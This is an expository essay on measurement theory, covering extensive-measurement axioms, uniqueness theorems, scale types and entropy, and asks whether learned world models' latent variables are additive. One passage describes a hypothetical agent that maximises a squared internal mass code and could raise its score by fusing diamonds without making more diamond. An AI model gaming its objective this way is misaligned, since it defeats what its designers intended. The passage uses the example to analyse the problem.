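# Can learned world models recover additive physical quantities, or only their order?

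## What it means for a model's internal variable to add up

A world model is a learned system that encodes observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and simulated environments, usually as neural networks trained on video or sensor readings. Much of what they predict depends on physical quantities, such as how heavy a crate is or how much water a tank holds, so a trained model may well contain an internal variable that rises whenever the mass of an object rises. Mass is also additive, meaning that the mass of two bodies together is the sum of their separate masses. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent properties of things, offers a way to ask whether the model's variable is additive too.

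Suppose a network stores one number for each of three bodies with masses of 1, 2 and 3 kg. That number might be the mass m in kilograms, its square, or its natural logarithm.

| | Code m | Code m² | Code log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg body | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 kg body | 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 3 kg body | 3 | 9 | 1.10 |
| Sum of the codes for 1 kg and 2 kg | 3 | 5 | 0.69 |

All three codes rank the bodies identically, but the codes of the 1 kg and 2 kg bodies add up to the code of the 3 kg body only when the code is m. The squared codes sum to 5, which is the code of a body of about 2.24 kg. The logarithmic codes sum to 0.69, which is the code of the 2 kg body alone. If the masses were in grams, the logarithmic codes would sum to the code of a body of two tonnes.

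None of this need hurt the network's predictions. Suppose it must predict how fast each body accelerates under a push of 6 newtons. The answer is 6/m, or 6, 3 and 2 metres per second squared. A network that stores m can divide directly. One that stores m² can take the square root first, and one that stores log m can apply the exponential function first. Later layers can learn either correction, and the outputs are then identical, so no one could tell from the predictions alone which of the three quantities the network stores.

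### World models and their latent variables

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the usual parts of a world model as an encoder, which compresses images or other raw readings into an internal state, and a transition predictor, which computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) requires the state to summarise more than the current observation, change in a way that helps predict the future, and reflect the consequences of actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a broader definition, under which a network can qualify by representing the present state of the world, even if it cannot simulate actions. The problem of the three codes arises under either definition.

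The numbers in the internal state are latent variables, meaning that the model infers them from observations and nobody observes them directly. Some authors also use the term for the hidden quantities of the world itself. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) describes a world with hidden quantities such as position, velocity or colour. An unknown process turns these into data, much as graphics software renders a scene into an image, and the encoder is meant to reverse that process. The encoder succeeds if it recovers the hidden quantities "up to" some family of changes that the data cannot rule out, such as a rotation of the axes.

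For a single amount like mass, that family can be very large. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) explains why for models that generate data through a decoder, a function from latent values to observations. If every latent value is recoded by a smooth function with a smooth inverse, a new decoder can apply the inverse and then do what the old decoder did. Provided the distribution that the model assumes over latent values changes to match, the two models give every possible dataset the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Squaring and taking logarithms are both such recodings when masses are positive. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) gathers all the recodings that leave a model's data distribution unchanged into one set. Identifiability is the extent to which data determine a model's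 latent variables, and researchers state it by naming the transformations that the data don't rule out.

Adding a transition predictor does not by itself remove the ambiguity. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a world model faithful if different states of the environment never share a code and predicting forward from a state's code gives the same result as encoding the environment's next state. For a bucket that gains 1 kg of water at every step, a model can be faithful whether it encodes the mass m as m, m² or ln m. With m, the transition adds 1. With m², it takes the square root, adds 1 and squares the result, so a step from 2 kg to 3 kg takes the code from 4 to 9. With ln m, it applies the exponential, adds 1 and takes the logarithm, so the same step takes the code from 0.69 to 1.10.

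Training may still favour one code in practice, because adding 1 is simpler to learn than the other two functions. This bias would come from the network's design and the training method, and accurate predictions are not evidence for it.

### What different scales allow

An increasing transformation is a function f that preserves order, so if x is smaller than y, then f(x) is smaller than f(y). In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the ways their numbers can be transformed while the scale still does everything it did before.

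An ordinal scale records only order, so any increasing transformation of its values preserves the information. The standard example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest. A geologist could relabel the hardest mineral 50 without losing any information. On an interval scale, only the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Celsius is an interval scale, and converting it to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 keeps equal temperature gaps equal. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale has a meaningful zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. Mass in kilograms is a ratio scale, so an object with twice the mass of another in kilograms also has twice its mass in pounds.

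Suppes (2009) states in *Measurement Theory and Engineering* that a numerical statement has empirical meaning only if its truth value stays the same under every transformation the scale allows. "The code of the 3 kg body is the sum of the other two codes" is true if the code is m and false if it is m², although both put the bodies in the same order. So if we know only that a latent variable orders bodies correctly, the statement has no empirical meaning for that variable, even if it holds for the numbers in one network.

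Averages fail in the same way, as Stevens warned. The average mass of the 1 kg and 3 kg bodies is 2 kg, but averaging their squared codes and converting back gives about 2.24 kg, and doing the same with their logarithmic codes gives about 1.73 kg. Researchers routinely average a network's internal values over many inputs when analysing it, which means they assume, even if unintentionally, that the values capture more than order.

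An interval scale comes closer to addition but does not guarantee it. A network might well store mass m as 2m + 5, since network layers routinely add constants. The three bodies, with masses 1, 2 and 3, then have the codes 7, 9 and 11, and 7 plus 9 is not 11. Subtracting 5, the code for zero mass, gives 2, 4 and 6, which do add. This correction is easy if the code for zero mass is known, but that code cannot be determined from the order of the codes alone.

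### Quantities that add over parts

Whether a variable should add depends on the quantity it represents as well as on the code. IUPAC's *extensive quantity* (2025), an entry in the terminology of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, defines it as a quantity whose magnitude is additive for subsystems. Mass and volume are extensive. The companion entry, IUPAC's *intensive quantity* (2014), covers quantities whose magnitude does not depend on the extent of the system, such as temperature. Combining one litre of water at 20 degrees with another litre at 20 degrees gives two litres at 20 degrees.

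A quantity's type of scale does not determine whether it is additive. Temperature in kelvins and density are both measured on ratio scales, which have a meaningful zero, but neither adds when someone pours two liquids together. A model whose internal variable was exactly proportional to density would have recovered density perfectly, and that variable should still fail a test for addition.

Whether a quantity is additive also depends on how objects are combined. Measurement theorists call an operation that combines two objects into one a concatenation. *Representational Measurement Theory*, by Luce and Suppes, describes concatenation for mass as putting both bodies on the same pan of a balance. For electrical resistance, it can be connecting two resistors in series. Two 2-ohm resistors have a total resistance of 4 ohms in series, but 1 ohm in parallel. To ask whether a latent variable is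 additive, we therefore have to specify how the objects are combined. An additive representation assigns numbers to objects so that their order is preserved and a combined object gets the sum of its parts' numbers.

Whether a variable adds up matters when a goal about amounts is stated in a model's own variables. Suppose a designer wants an agent to make more diamond, and sets it to raise the total, over all stones, of an internal variable that tracks each stone's mass m. If the variable equals m, that total is the mass of diamond. If it equals m², one stone of 4 grams scores 16 and four stones of 1 gram score 4 in total, so the agent can raise its score by fusing stones without making any diamond. If it equals log m, the result depends on the unit. In grams, the single stone scores 1.39 and the four small stones score 0, while in milligrams the single stone scores 8.3 and the four small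 stones score 27.6. Tests that compare single stones can't reveal the problem, because all three variables agree about which of two stones is heavier. Klindt and colleagues have a related reason for wanting more than good prediction. In their account, a planner can work in the learned variables at the same cost as in the true ones because the learned variables are a linear function of the true ones.

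### Presence, coordinates and reconstruction

Three questions about a model and an amount are easy to confuse: whether the model contains information about the amount, whether its own coordinate for the amount is additive, and whether an outsider can reconstruct an additive coordinate from the model's behaviour.

Information about mass is present if some function of the internal state returns the mass. All three codes, m, m² and log m, meet this condition. On its own this is a weak finding, because the raw input may meet it too. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its theory that each observation contains the full state, so the learner's only difficulty is undoing a nonlinear change of coordinates. Li and colleagues therefore count a network as containing a world model only if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal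 state to the state of the world. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a known quantity from a frozen model's internal state. A linear probe can read mass exactly from m but only approximately from m² or log m. A more flexible probe can read it from all three, but for m² and log m it has to learn the square root or the exponential from labels in kilograms, so the additive scale comes from the labels.

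To test whether the model's own coordinate is additive, we leave the stored numbers as they are, encode two bodies separately and then together, and check whether the code for the pair is the sum of the two separate codes. The squared and logarithmic codes fail this test even though they contain the mass in full. It can be unclear which coordinate to test because, as *DSReg* (2026) stresses, a representation can avoid collapsing to a constant and still hold the world's variables only as an invertible mixture. One unit of a network might store mass plus temperature and another mass minus temperature. Neither unit tracks mass alone, but half their sum does, and that combination may be additive. Accurate output also can't show whether an internal variable adds. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table, without containing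 anything that deserves to be called a model.

An experimenter may be able to reconstruct an additive coordinate even when the model's own coordinate is not additive. Suppose the network stores m², and she can present it with combined bodies. She picks one body as a unit and encodes one copy, then two copies together, then three. The codes are 1, 4 and 9. This series of equal copies is called a standard sequence, and she can use it like the marks on a ruler. She relabels the codes 1, 2 and 3, then gives any other body a number according to where its code falls among them, using smaller units for a finer reading. This undoes the squaring, and she doesn't need to know that the network squares mass or have any labels in kilograms. Syrota and colleagues do something comparable when they identify distances between latent points instead of the latent coordinates themselves.

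How far this works depends on what the model represents. If a network has learned only to say which of two single bodies is heavier, any increasing transformation of its internal variable would work equally well, so its behaviour gives no basis for defining a sum. Combining bodies is the most direct way to get the missing information, though perhaps not the only one. Stevens maintained that, with three suitably constructed balances, one could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights on the same pan.

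Even a successful reconstruction leaves a choice of convention. If a network stored 2 to the power m, the three bodies would have the codes 2, 4 and 8, and combining bodies would correspond to multiplying their codes. Suppes notes that there is no mathematical reason to prefer the additive version to the multiplicative one, since each translates into the other without loss. The experimenter learns that some relabelling of the codes turns the model's rule for combining bodies into addition. No relabelling could do this if the model gave the same two bodies a different code when they arrived in the other order, or if it ranked one body above another and then reversed the ranking once a third body joined each of them.

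## Axioms that turn comparing and combining into addition

The commutativity axiom rules out such effects of arrival order, and the monotonicity axiom rules out such reversals in ranking. Both belong to the theory of extensive measurement, which sets out what must be true of an ordering and a concatenation before numbers can represent combining as addition. The axioms concern only which of two objects has more of something and how combined objects compare, so they can be stated without numbers.

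Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace the theory to Hermann von Helmholtz, who showed in 1887 that physically plausible assumptions about ordering and combining guarantee an additive representation. Otto Hölder published an improved version in 1901, and Suppes proposed new axioms in 1951. The standard treatment is now the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky.

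Results of this kind are representation theorems. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) explain that these theorems prove that a system of objects has the same structure as a system of numbers. They also warn that a finite collection of objects will always match some numerical system if we allow contrived relations between the numbers. An additive representation is valuable because it uses only familiar relations, "at least as large as" and "plus".

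### Seven axioms on a pan balance

On a pan balance, a ≽ b means that the pan holding a sinks or stays level when b is on the other pan. If a's pan sinks, a ≻ b, and if the two balance, a ~ b. The combination a ∘ b is a and b together on one pan.

| Axiom | Condition | On the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Either a ≽ b or b ≽ a (or both), and if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c | Every pair gives a result, and the results never run in a circle |
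| Associativity | (a ∘ b) ∘ c ~ a ∘ (b ∘ c) | Bagging a with b first weighs the same as bagging b with c first |
| Commutativity | a ∘ b ~ b ∘ a | The order of loading makes no difference |
| Monotonicity | a ≽ b exactly when a ∘ c ≽ b ∘ c | Adding equal weights to both pans never changes the result |
| Positivity | a ∘ b ≻ a | Adding any object makes a pan heavier |
| Solvability | If a ≻ b, then a ≻ b ∘ c for some c | Some object is so light that b still weighs less than a after we add it |
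| Archimedean condition | For any a and b, some number of copies of a outweighs b | Enough feathers outweigh any stone |

Luce and Suppes count associativity, commutativity, monotonicity and positivity as testable, and an experimenter can also check for a weak order. No number of weighings could verify any of these axioms for every object, but one counterexample would refute it. Positivity fails for a helium balloon weighed in air, because adding it makes the pan rise, which is one reason why the textbook balance stands in a vacuum. Monotonicity can fail for volume if combining means mixing. For example, 50 ml of water and 50 ml of alcohol have equal volumes, but adding 50 ml of water to each gives 100 ml for the water and about 97 ml for the alcohol.

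Hölder's axioms, as Narens and Luce restate them, do not include commutativity, but they imply it. They guarantee that objects can be assigned numbers that add when the objects are combined, and since x + y equals y + x, the order of combination does not matter.

The Archimedean condition is harder to test because no finite series of weighings can refute it. If a thousand feathers fail to outweigh a stone, ten thousand might succeed. But an additive representation in ordinary numbers requires the condition, because some multiple of any positive number exceeds any other number. Suppose someone ranks piles of coins by how many gold coins they contain, and counts silver coins only to break ties. Combining piles satisfies all five testable axioms, yet no number of silver coins ever outranks one gold coin. If we assign each pile its number of gold coins, the numbers add, but every pile of silver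 gets zero, so they miss the rankings that depend on silver.

In *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, Mundy (1987) argues that physical scales need only conditions close to this weaker kind of representation, and that physics gives no basis for assuming the Archimedean condition. In 1974, Narens had dropped the condition another way, by using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities.

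Addition does not require solvability. A set of weights of 1 g, 2 g, 3 g and so on has an additive representation but violates solvability, because no weight in the set can be added to the 2 g weight to give a total under 3 g. Narens and Luce call such an axiom structural, meaning that it restricts which systems the theorem covers. They report that *Axiomatic thermodynamics and extensive measurement* (Roberts and Luce, 1968) restates the Archimedean condition to obtain axioms that are necessary and sufficient for addition without solvability.

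### Counting copies to get numbers

The existence proof describes a procedure that someone with enough weights could start to carry out. She chooses a unit weight and builds a standard sequence from copies of it. To measure stone a, she puts n copies of it on one pan and finds the largest number N of units that does not outweigh them. Her estimate is N/n.

Suppose that a weighs √2 units (about 1.4142) and another stone b weighs √5 units (about 2.2361), though she doesn't know this.

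| Copies (n) | Units matched by a | Units matched by b | Units matched by a ∘ b | Estimates for a, b and a ∘ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 10 | 14 | 22 | 36 | 1.4, 2.2, 3.6 |
| 100 | 141 | 223 | 365 | 1.41, 2.23, 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,236 | 3,650 | 1.414, 2.236, 3.650 |

The copies never balance a whole number of units exactly, because √2 and √5 are irrational. But n copies of a weigh at least N units and less than N + 1, so each estimate is too low by less than 1/n. As n grows, the estimates converge to a single number, which we call φ(a).

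At n = 100, the separate counts for a and b are 141 and 223, which sum to 364, while the count for the pair is 365. The sum and the pair's count never differ by more than one unit. Suppose n copies of a match A units and n copies of b match B units. Monotonicity lets her combine the two comparisons, so both piles together weigh at least A + B units and less than A + B + 2. Associativity and commutativity let her re-sort the joint pile into n copies of a ∘ b, so the count for the pair is either A + B or A + B + 1. After she divides by n, the discrepancy is at most 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

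Unequal stones must also get different numbers. The Archimedean condition ensures that every count is finite and that no object gets the number zero, because enough copies of any object outweigh the unit. If a ≻ b, then by solvability some c satisfies a ≻ b ∘ c, so φ(a) is at least φ(b) + φ(c). Since φ(c) is positive, φ(a) is larger than φ(b). Choosing a different unit would only multiply all the numbers by the same constant.

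### When combining has a limit

Objects cannot be combined without limit in practice. Narens and Luce point out that pan balances collapse under too much weight, and that rods laid end to end need a flat platform, which has a finite length. A learned model can likewise take in only so many objects at once. Some quantities are also bounded in theory. For example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, but their sum cannot exceed 1.

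In 1969 Luce and Marley revised the axioms to allow for pairs of objects that cannot be combined. Luce and Suppes describe the main requirement on such partial operations: if a and b can be combined, then so can any two objects no larger than a and b respectively. For example, a balance that can hold two stones can also hold two lighter ones. The standard sequence now ends at the limit of what can be combined, so extra precision has to come from smaller units instead of more copies of the object.

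Suppose that each pan breaks under more than 2 units and that the stone again weighs √2 units, so even two copies of it are too heavy. The experimenter takes a set of equal grains and counts how many she can weigh against the stone without outweighing it, then does the same for the unit. With grains of 0.3 units, the counts are 4 and 3, a ratio of 1.333. With grains of 0.07 units they are 20 and 14, a ratio of 1.429, and with grains of 0.003 units they are 471 and 333, a ratio of 1.414. No pan holds more than 2 units. She needs finer and finer grains to approximate √2 more closely, and solvability guarantees that they exist.

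A fixed stock of weights still allows measurement, but only to a limited precision. Luce and Suppes give the example of a finite set of objects, any two of which balance. Each group's measure is the number of objects in it, and combining two groups that share no objects adds their measures. This needs no limiting process. With ten 1 g weights, one could find that a pebble weighs between 3 and 4 g, but could not narrow the range further.

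### Operations that hide addition and operations that rule it out

The familiar measure of a quantity is not always the one that adds. Suppose a spaceship passes the Earth at half the speed of light and fires a capsule forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship. According to special relativity, speeds u and v in the same direction, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Someone on Earth would therefore measure the capsule's speed as 1/1.25, or 0.8, rather than the sum of the two speeds, which is 1.

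The operation nonetheless satisfies all seven axioms for speeds above zero and below that of light. The Archimedean condition holds because repeated boosts of 0.5, which give 0.5, 0.8, 0.929, 0.976 and so on, never reach 1 but eventually pass any speed below it. So an additive representation must exist. Physicists call it rapidity, and it equals ½ ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)). A speed of 0.5 has a rapidity of 0.549, and a speed of 0.8 has twice that, 1.099, up to rounding. An experimenter who had never heard of relativity could find this scale by using the repeated boosts as a standard sequence. At everyday speeds, rapidity is nearly equal to speed, and even at 1% of the speed of light it is only 0.0100003. A model that stored speed perfectly would fail a test for addition under this operation, while one that stored rapidity would pass.

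For other operations, no relabelling can produce addition. Lengths add when rods are laid end to end, but if we lay them side by side with one end aligned, the bundle is as long as the longest rod. Two equal rods make a bundle no longer than either, which breaks positivity. An additive representation would need φ(a) = φ(a) + φ(a), so every rod would get the number zero. Monotonicity also fails, because a 1 m rod and a 2 m rod each make a 3 m bundle when laid beside a 3 m rod. Any increasing transformation of the lengths describes the bundles equally well, so someone who only watched rods laid side by side would learn nothing about length beyond order.

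Averaging also rules out addition, but it gives more information than taking the maximum. Mixing equal amounts of a gas at two temperatures averages the temperatures, so again a ∘ a ~ a. Associativity also fails, because averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 8 gives 4, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 8 gives 2. Narens and Luce describe a weaker condition, bisymmetry, which Pfanzagl used in 1959. It requires that when we combine four things in two pairs and then combine the results, swapping the second and third things makes no difference. Pfanzagl proved that, under this and some other conditions, we can assign numbers that make the operation a weighted average. These numbers represent both which of two temperatures is higher and how far apart they are.

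### Entropy from an ordering of states

Roberts and Luce connected extensive measurement with thermodynamics. Later, *A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1998) showed how to derive an additive entropy from an ordering of states. In that paper, a state Y is adiabatically accessible from a state X if someone can change X into Y using only a weight, which may rise or fall, and a device that ends as it began. The process can be violent, as when someone lets go of a piston and compressed hydrogen expands explosively. The expanded state is accessible from the compressed one, but the compressed state is not accessible from the expanded one, because recompressing the gas with a falling weight leaves it with more energy than it had at the start.

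Concatenation here means putting two systems side by side. There is also a scaling operation, which takes 1 kg of water in some state to, say, 0.3 kg of water with the same pressure and temperature. Lieb and Yngvason make six assumptions about accessibility:

- Every state is accessible from itself.
- If Y is accessible from X, and Z from Y, then Z is accessible from X.
- Two changes that are possible separately are possible side by side.
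- A change that is possible for a system is possible for a scaled copy of it.
- Splitting a system into scaled copies of itself, or recombining them, is always possible.
- If a change is possible with the help of ever smaller specks of other matter, it is possible without them.

From these they derive a cancellation law, which resembles monotonicity. If X beside Z can become Y beside Z, then X alone can become Y. They also need a comparison hypothesis, under which at least one of any two states of a system is accessible from the other. On a pan balance, this would just mean that any two objects can be compared. Earlier authors essentially assumed the comparison hypothesis, but Lieb and Yngvason derive it from further axioms, including some about thermal contact. In their longer treatment, *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, they state that an entropy function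 exists exactly when the six axioms and the comparison hypothesis hold.

Their construction replaces copies of a unit weight with mixtures of two reference states. For example, the references could be 1 kg of water at 280 K, with entropy 0, and 1 kg at 360 K, with entropy 1, if we ignore small changes in volume and heat capacity. To find the entropy of 1 kg at 320 K, we ask how much of it could start at 360 K, with the rest at 280 K, if all of it must end at 320 K.

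If half the water starts hot, a perfect heat engine running between the two halves leaves all of it at 317.5 K, and a falling weight can then drive a paddle that heats it to 320 K by stirring. If 60% starts hot, even a perfect engine leaves the water at 325.6 K, and no process that uses only a weight and a device can then cool all of it. The threshold is 53.1% hot water, so the entropy of 1 kg at 320 K is 0.531.

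Temperature puts these states in the same order as entropy does, with 320 K halfway between the references, but only the entropies add. Two kilograms at 320 K have a total entropy of about 1.063, and they can reach another pair of states if and only if their total entropy does not fall. So we could cool one kilogram to 280 K only if the other ended at 365.7 K or above.

Lieb and Yngvason regard this additivity as startling, though textbooks often take it for granted. We can work out which joint changes are possible by comparing total entropy before and after, without knowing how the systems interact. Additivity also links the entropy scales of unrelated systems. Multiplying water's entropy by 29 would still order the states of water correctly. But the entropies of water and hydrogen can share a common unit in which their sums correctly predict which changes the two can undergo together.

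The derivation requires scaling a system, so Lieb and Yngvason accept that it is unsuitable for single atoms or stars. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) adds that when a system's parts are correlated, the usual statistical entropy may have these properties only approximately, as the system grows large. For states that are not in equilibrium, Yngvason reports in *Entropy and Adiabatic Accessibility* (2025) that it generally takes more than one entropy function to determine which changes are possible.

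### Sums that nobody has made

One objection to all these theorems is that no real experiment satisfies their axioms. Suppose a balance cannot detect differences below 1 g. A 100 g stone then balances a 100.7 g stone, which balances a 101.4 g stone. But the 101.4 g stone outweighs the 100 g stone, so the results do not even form a weak order.

Mundy (1987) raises a deeper objection in *The Metaphysics of Quantity*. The usual axioms require that for any two actual objects, there is another actual object equal to their sum, and Mundy argues that this is probably false. Luce and Marley's version has the same problem, because it is still implausible that every sum below the limit exists. It also provides no scale above the limit, where we may want to measure astronomical distances. The existence of sums could not be a law of nature either, because the laws involving length would survive if an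 accident destroyed every object exactly two metres long. We could instead read the axioms as claims about which objects someone could build, but Mundy thinks no observation could then settle whether they are true.

The objection seems weaker for the pan balance than for rods, because placing two stones on a pan is enough to combine them. The exact copies and ever finer grains are harder to obtain.

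Mundy's own solution is realist. It treats order and addition as relations between magnitudes, such as being 2 kg or being 3 kg, and not between the objects that have them. The sum of 2 kg and 3 kg is 5 kg even if nothing in the universe weighs 5 kg. Since magnitudes are theoretical entities, we do not need to find an object for each one, and the same axioms can cover mass, length and every other extensive quantity. However, we can no longer check the axioms directly by weighing things.

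Perry (2023), in *Explanatory Problems for Mass Additivity and Dynamics*, argues that this view leaves a coincidence unexplained. In Newtonian mechanics, two colliding particles exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the ratio of their accelerations is the inverse of the ratio of their masses. The laws fix how each particle moves, and therefore how any object made of those particles moves. If facts about which masses add up to which others were independent of the laws of motion, it would be unclear why an object made of a 2 kg part and a 3 kg part moves approximately as a 5 kg body should.

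Perry offers a different basis for length and volume. *Properly Extensive Quantities* (Perry, 2015) introduced a class of quantities that constrain which parts an object must have, and *On Mereology and Metricality* (Perry, 2024) uses this class to define ratios without referring to other objects. One object is shorter than another if their lengths differ and the first is the same length as some part of the second.

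To compare two volumes, we fit as many copies of the smaller one, a, as we can into the larger one, b. In Perry's example, b contains three copies of a and a remainder. That remainder fits into a twice and leaves a second remainder. The second remainder fits into the first exactly twice. So a consists of 5 copies of the smallest piece and b of 17, and the ratio of their volumes is 17/5, or 3.4. If the process never ended, the infinite list of counts would still determine one real number. The standard sequence lies inside b, so nobody has to find or build anything larger than b.

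With mass, however, a heavier object need not have a part that matches the mass of a lighter one. A muon is a particle with more mass than an electron, but standard particle physics treats it as having no parts. Perry therefore classes mass and charge as merely additive. Their ratios have to come from something other than an object's parts, such as a balance or the accelerations of colliding bodies.

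## How much freedom the numbers keep: the uniqueness theorems

We can measure ratios of mass with a balance because every additive scale for mass gives the same ratios. Luce and Narens (1983), in *Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement*, state the general result that any two additive representations of the same objects differ only by a positive factor.

### Why only the unit is free

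Suppose two laboratories weigh the same objects, and each assigns numbers that preserve order and add when objects are combined. Call the first laboratory's numbers φ and the second's ψ. Let h be the function that converts φ into ψ, so ψ(a) = h(φ(a)). This function exists because two objects with the same φ balance each other and therefore have the same ψ. It is increasing because both laboratories put the objects in the same order.

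It also preserves sums. If a and b have the numbers x and y in the first laboratory, then a ∘ b has x + y there. The second laboratory gives a ∘ b the number h(x + y), which must equal h(x) + h(y) because its scale is additive too. So

h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y).

Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation. To solve it, assume that every positive number belongs to some object, and write α for h(1).

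1. Adding x to itself n times gives h(nx) = n·h(x).
2. Since n copies of 1/n make 1, h(1/n) = α/n. Since k copies of 1/n make k/n, h(k/n) = αk/n. So h multiplies every fraction by α.
3. An irrational number such as √2 lies between fractions. Because h is increasing, h(√2) lies between 1.414α and 1.415α, then between 1.4142α and 1.4143α, and so on. The only number in all these intervals is α√2.

Therefore h(x) = αx for every x. For a conversion from grams to pounds, α is about 0.0022.

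If the laboratories had only compared single objects, the equation would drop out and any increasing h would do, including squaring.

How much freedom the numbers keep also depends on whether the experimenter has copies of the objects. Suppose she has three stones, a, b and c, in increasing order of weight. She can weigh any group of them against any other, but she has no copies, and she finds that a and b together outweigh c. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 fit every comparison she can make. So do 5, 6 and 7, and so do 1, 1,000 and 1,000.5. Each assignment is additive, yet c weighs twice as much as a in the first, 1.4 times as much in the second and about a thousand times as much in the third. With enough copies of a, she could determine the ratio by counting how many it takes to match c.

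A different operation gives a different equation. *Classification of Concatenation Measurement Structures according to Scale Type* (Luce and Narens, 1985) works through averaging, where x and y combine into (x + y)/2. The conversion h must now turn averages into averages, and the increasing functions that do this are h(x) = rx + s, with r positive. Someone who knew only how equal amounts of water at different temperatures mix could therefore recover temperature on an interval scale.

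### Scale types as symmetries

Stevens classified scales by the transformations they allow, but Luce (1996) recalls in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* that it was long unclear why his list was so short. Narens (1981), in *On the Scales of Measurement*, looked for the answer in the symmetries of the objects themselves. If every weight in a laboratory were replaced with one twice as heavy, every comparison on the balance would come out as before, and any two weights that together matched a third would still match it. A replacement that preserves the order and all the other relations is called an automorphism.

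Narens shows that when the numbers in use fill the whole range, the automorphisms correspond one to one with the permitted changes of scale. They are still different, because doubling the weights changes the weights themselves, while halving the unit changes only the numbers we write down. Luce complains that traditional accounts of physical units failed to distinguish the two, because both appear in the formulas as multiplication by a constant.

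The scale type of a structure is a pair of numbers (M, N) that describes its group of automorphisms:

- M, the degree of homogeneity, is the largest number of objects that automorphisms can move at will. Any M objects, listed in order, can go to the places of any other M objects in the same order.
- N, the degree of uniqueness, is the smallest number of objects whose destinations determine where everything else goes.

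Mass has type (1, 1), since exactly one rescaling takes a 2 kg weight to a 7 kg weight. An interval scale of temperature has type (2, 2), since we can send the freezing and boiling points of water to any two temperatures in the same order, and those two choices determine the whole transformation. If only order matters, no finite number of such choices determines the transformation.

The main theorem, due to Narens and to Theodore Alper, applies when the objects are ordered like the number line, without gaps or end points, the structure is homogeneous, so that M is at least 1, and N is finite. Luce (1988), in *Measurement representations of ordered, relational structures with archimedean ordered translations*, states that the only possible types are then (1, 1), a ratio scale; (2, 2), an interval scale or its logarithmic equivalent; and (1, 2), which lies between them. In his 1996 review,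 Luce mentions no serious example of type (1, 2).

The hard part of the proof is showing that the automorphisms that move every object, together with the identity, form a group with an Archimedean ordering. Hölder's theorem then lets us represent these automorphisms as multiplications by positive numbers, and we can label each object by the multiplication that carries a chosen reference object to it.

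Each condition excludes real cases. Homogeneity excludes structures in which some object is special, such as a zero or a maximum speed. It also excludes the rule that combines x and y into x + y + x²y². Under this rule small amounts nearly add but large ones do not, so no rescaling preserves it, and its only automorphism leaves everything in place. The no-gaps condition excludes structures on the rational numbers, where Luce reports that Peter Cameron found examples of every type (M, N) with M smaller than N.

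When N is infinite, the structure may be purely ordinal, or it may preserve more than order but less than an interval scale. Luce gives an example of the second case from later work by Narens, in which a balance cannot detect differences of 1 g or less. The allowed transformations can distort the readings within one gram freely, provided the same distortion repeats in every other gram.

Fred Roberts found a test for the purely ordinal case, and Luce and Narens include it in their 1985 paper. If every relation in a structure on the number line involves at most M objects, and the structure is M-point homogeneous, then it carries no information beyond order. A combining operation relates three objects, the two parts and the result. So if automorphisms can move any three objects to the places of any other three in the same order, the operation adds no information beyond order. An example is laying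 rods side by side, where the longest rod sets the length of the bundle.

A ratio scale does not guarantee addition either. Luce and Narens give the example of a rule that combines x and y into x + y + √(xy). Multiplying both inputs by 10 multiplies the result by 10, and the scale type is (1, 1), as for mass. But combining 1 with 1, then the result with 4, gives about 10.46, while combining 1 with the combination of 1 and 4 gives about 10.65. The rule is therefore not associative, so no relabelling can turn it into addition. Evidence that a network's variable has a natural zero and stable ratios would not show that the variable is additive.

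### Which statements survive a change of scale

By Suppes's criterion, a numerical statement is empirically meaningful if no transformation in the group changes its truth value. In the table, r and p are positive, and s can be any number.

| Scale | Allowed changes | "a is twice b" | "a plus b exceeds c" | A comparison that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | x → rx | Meaningful | Meaningful | Both of these |
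| Type (1, 2) | x → rxᵖ, where p is a whole-number power of a fixed k | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | a/b exceeds c/d |
| Log-interval | x → rxᵖ, for any p | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | a/b exceeds c/d |
| Interval | x → rx + s | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | a − b exceeds c − d |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | a exceeds b |

For the second statement, let a, b and c be 2, 2 and 3. Then a + b is 4, which exceeds c. Squaring the values, which a log-interval or ordinal scale allows, gives 4, 4 and 9, and the statement fails because 8 is less than 9. Subtracting 2 from the original values, which an interval scale allows, gives 0, 0 and 1, and the statement fails again. On a ratio scale, rescaling multiplies both sides by the same positive factor, so the comparison cannot change.

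The statement in the table is about numbers, but anyone with a balance can check the statement "stones a and b together outweigh c" without choosing a numerical scale. An additive representation is useful because it ensures that the two statements are either both true or both false.

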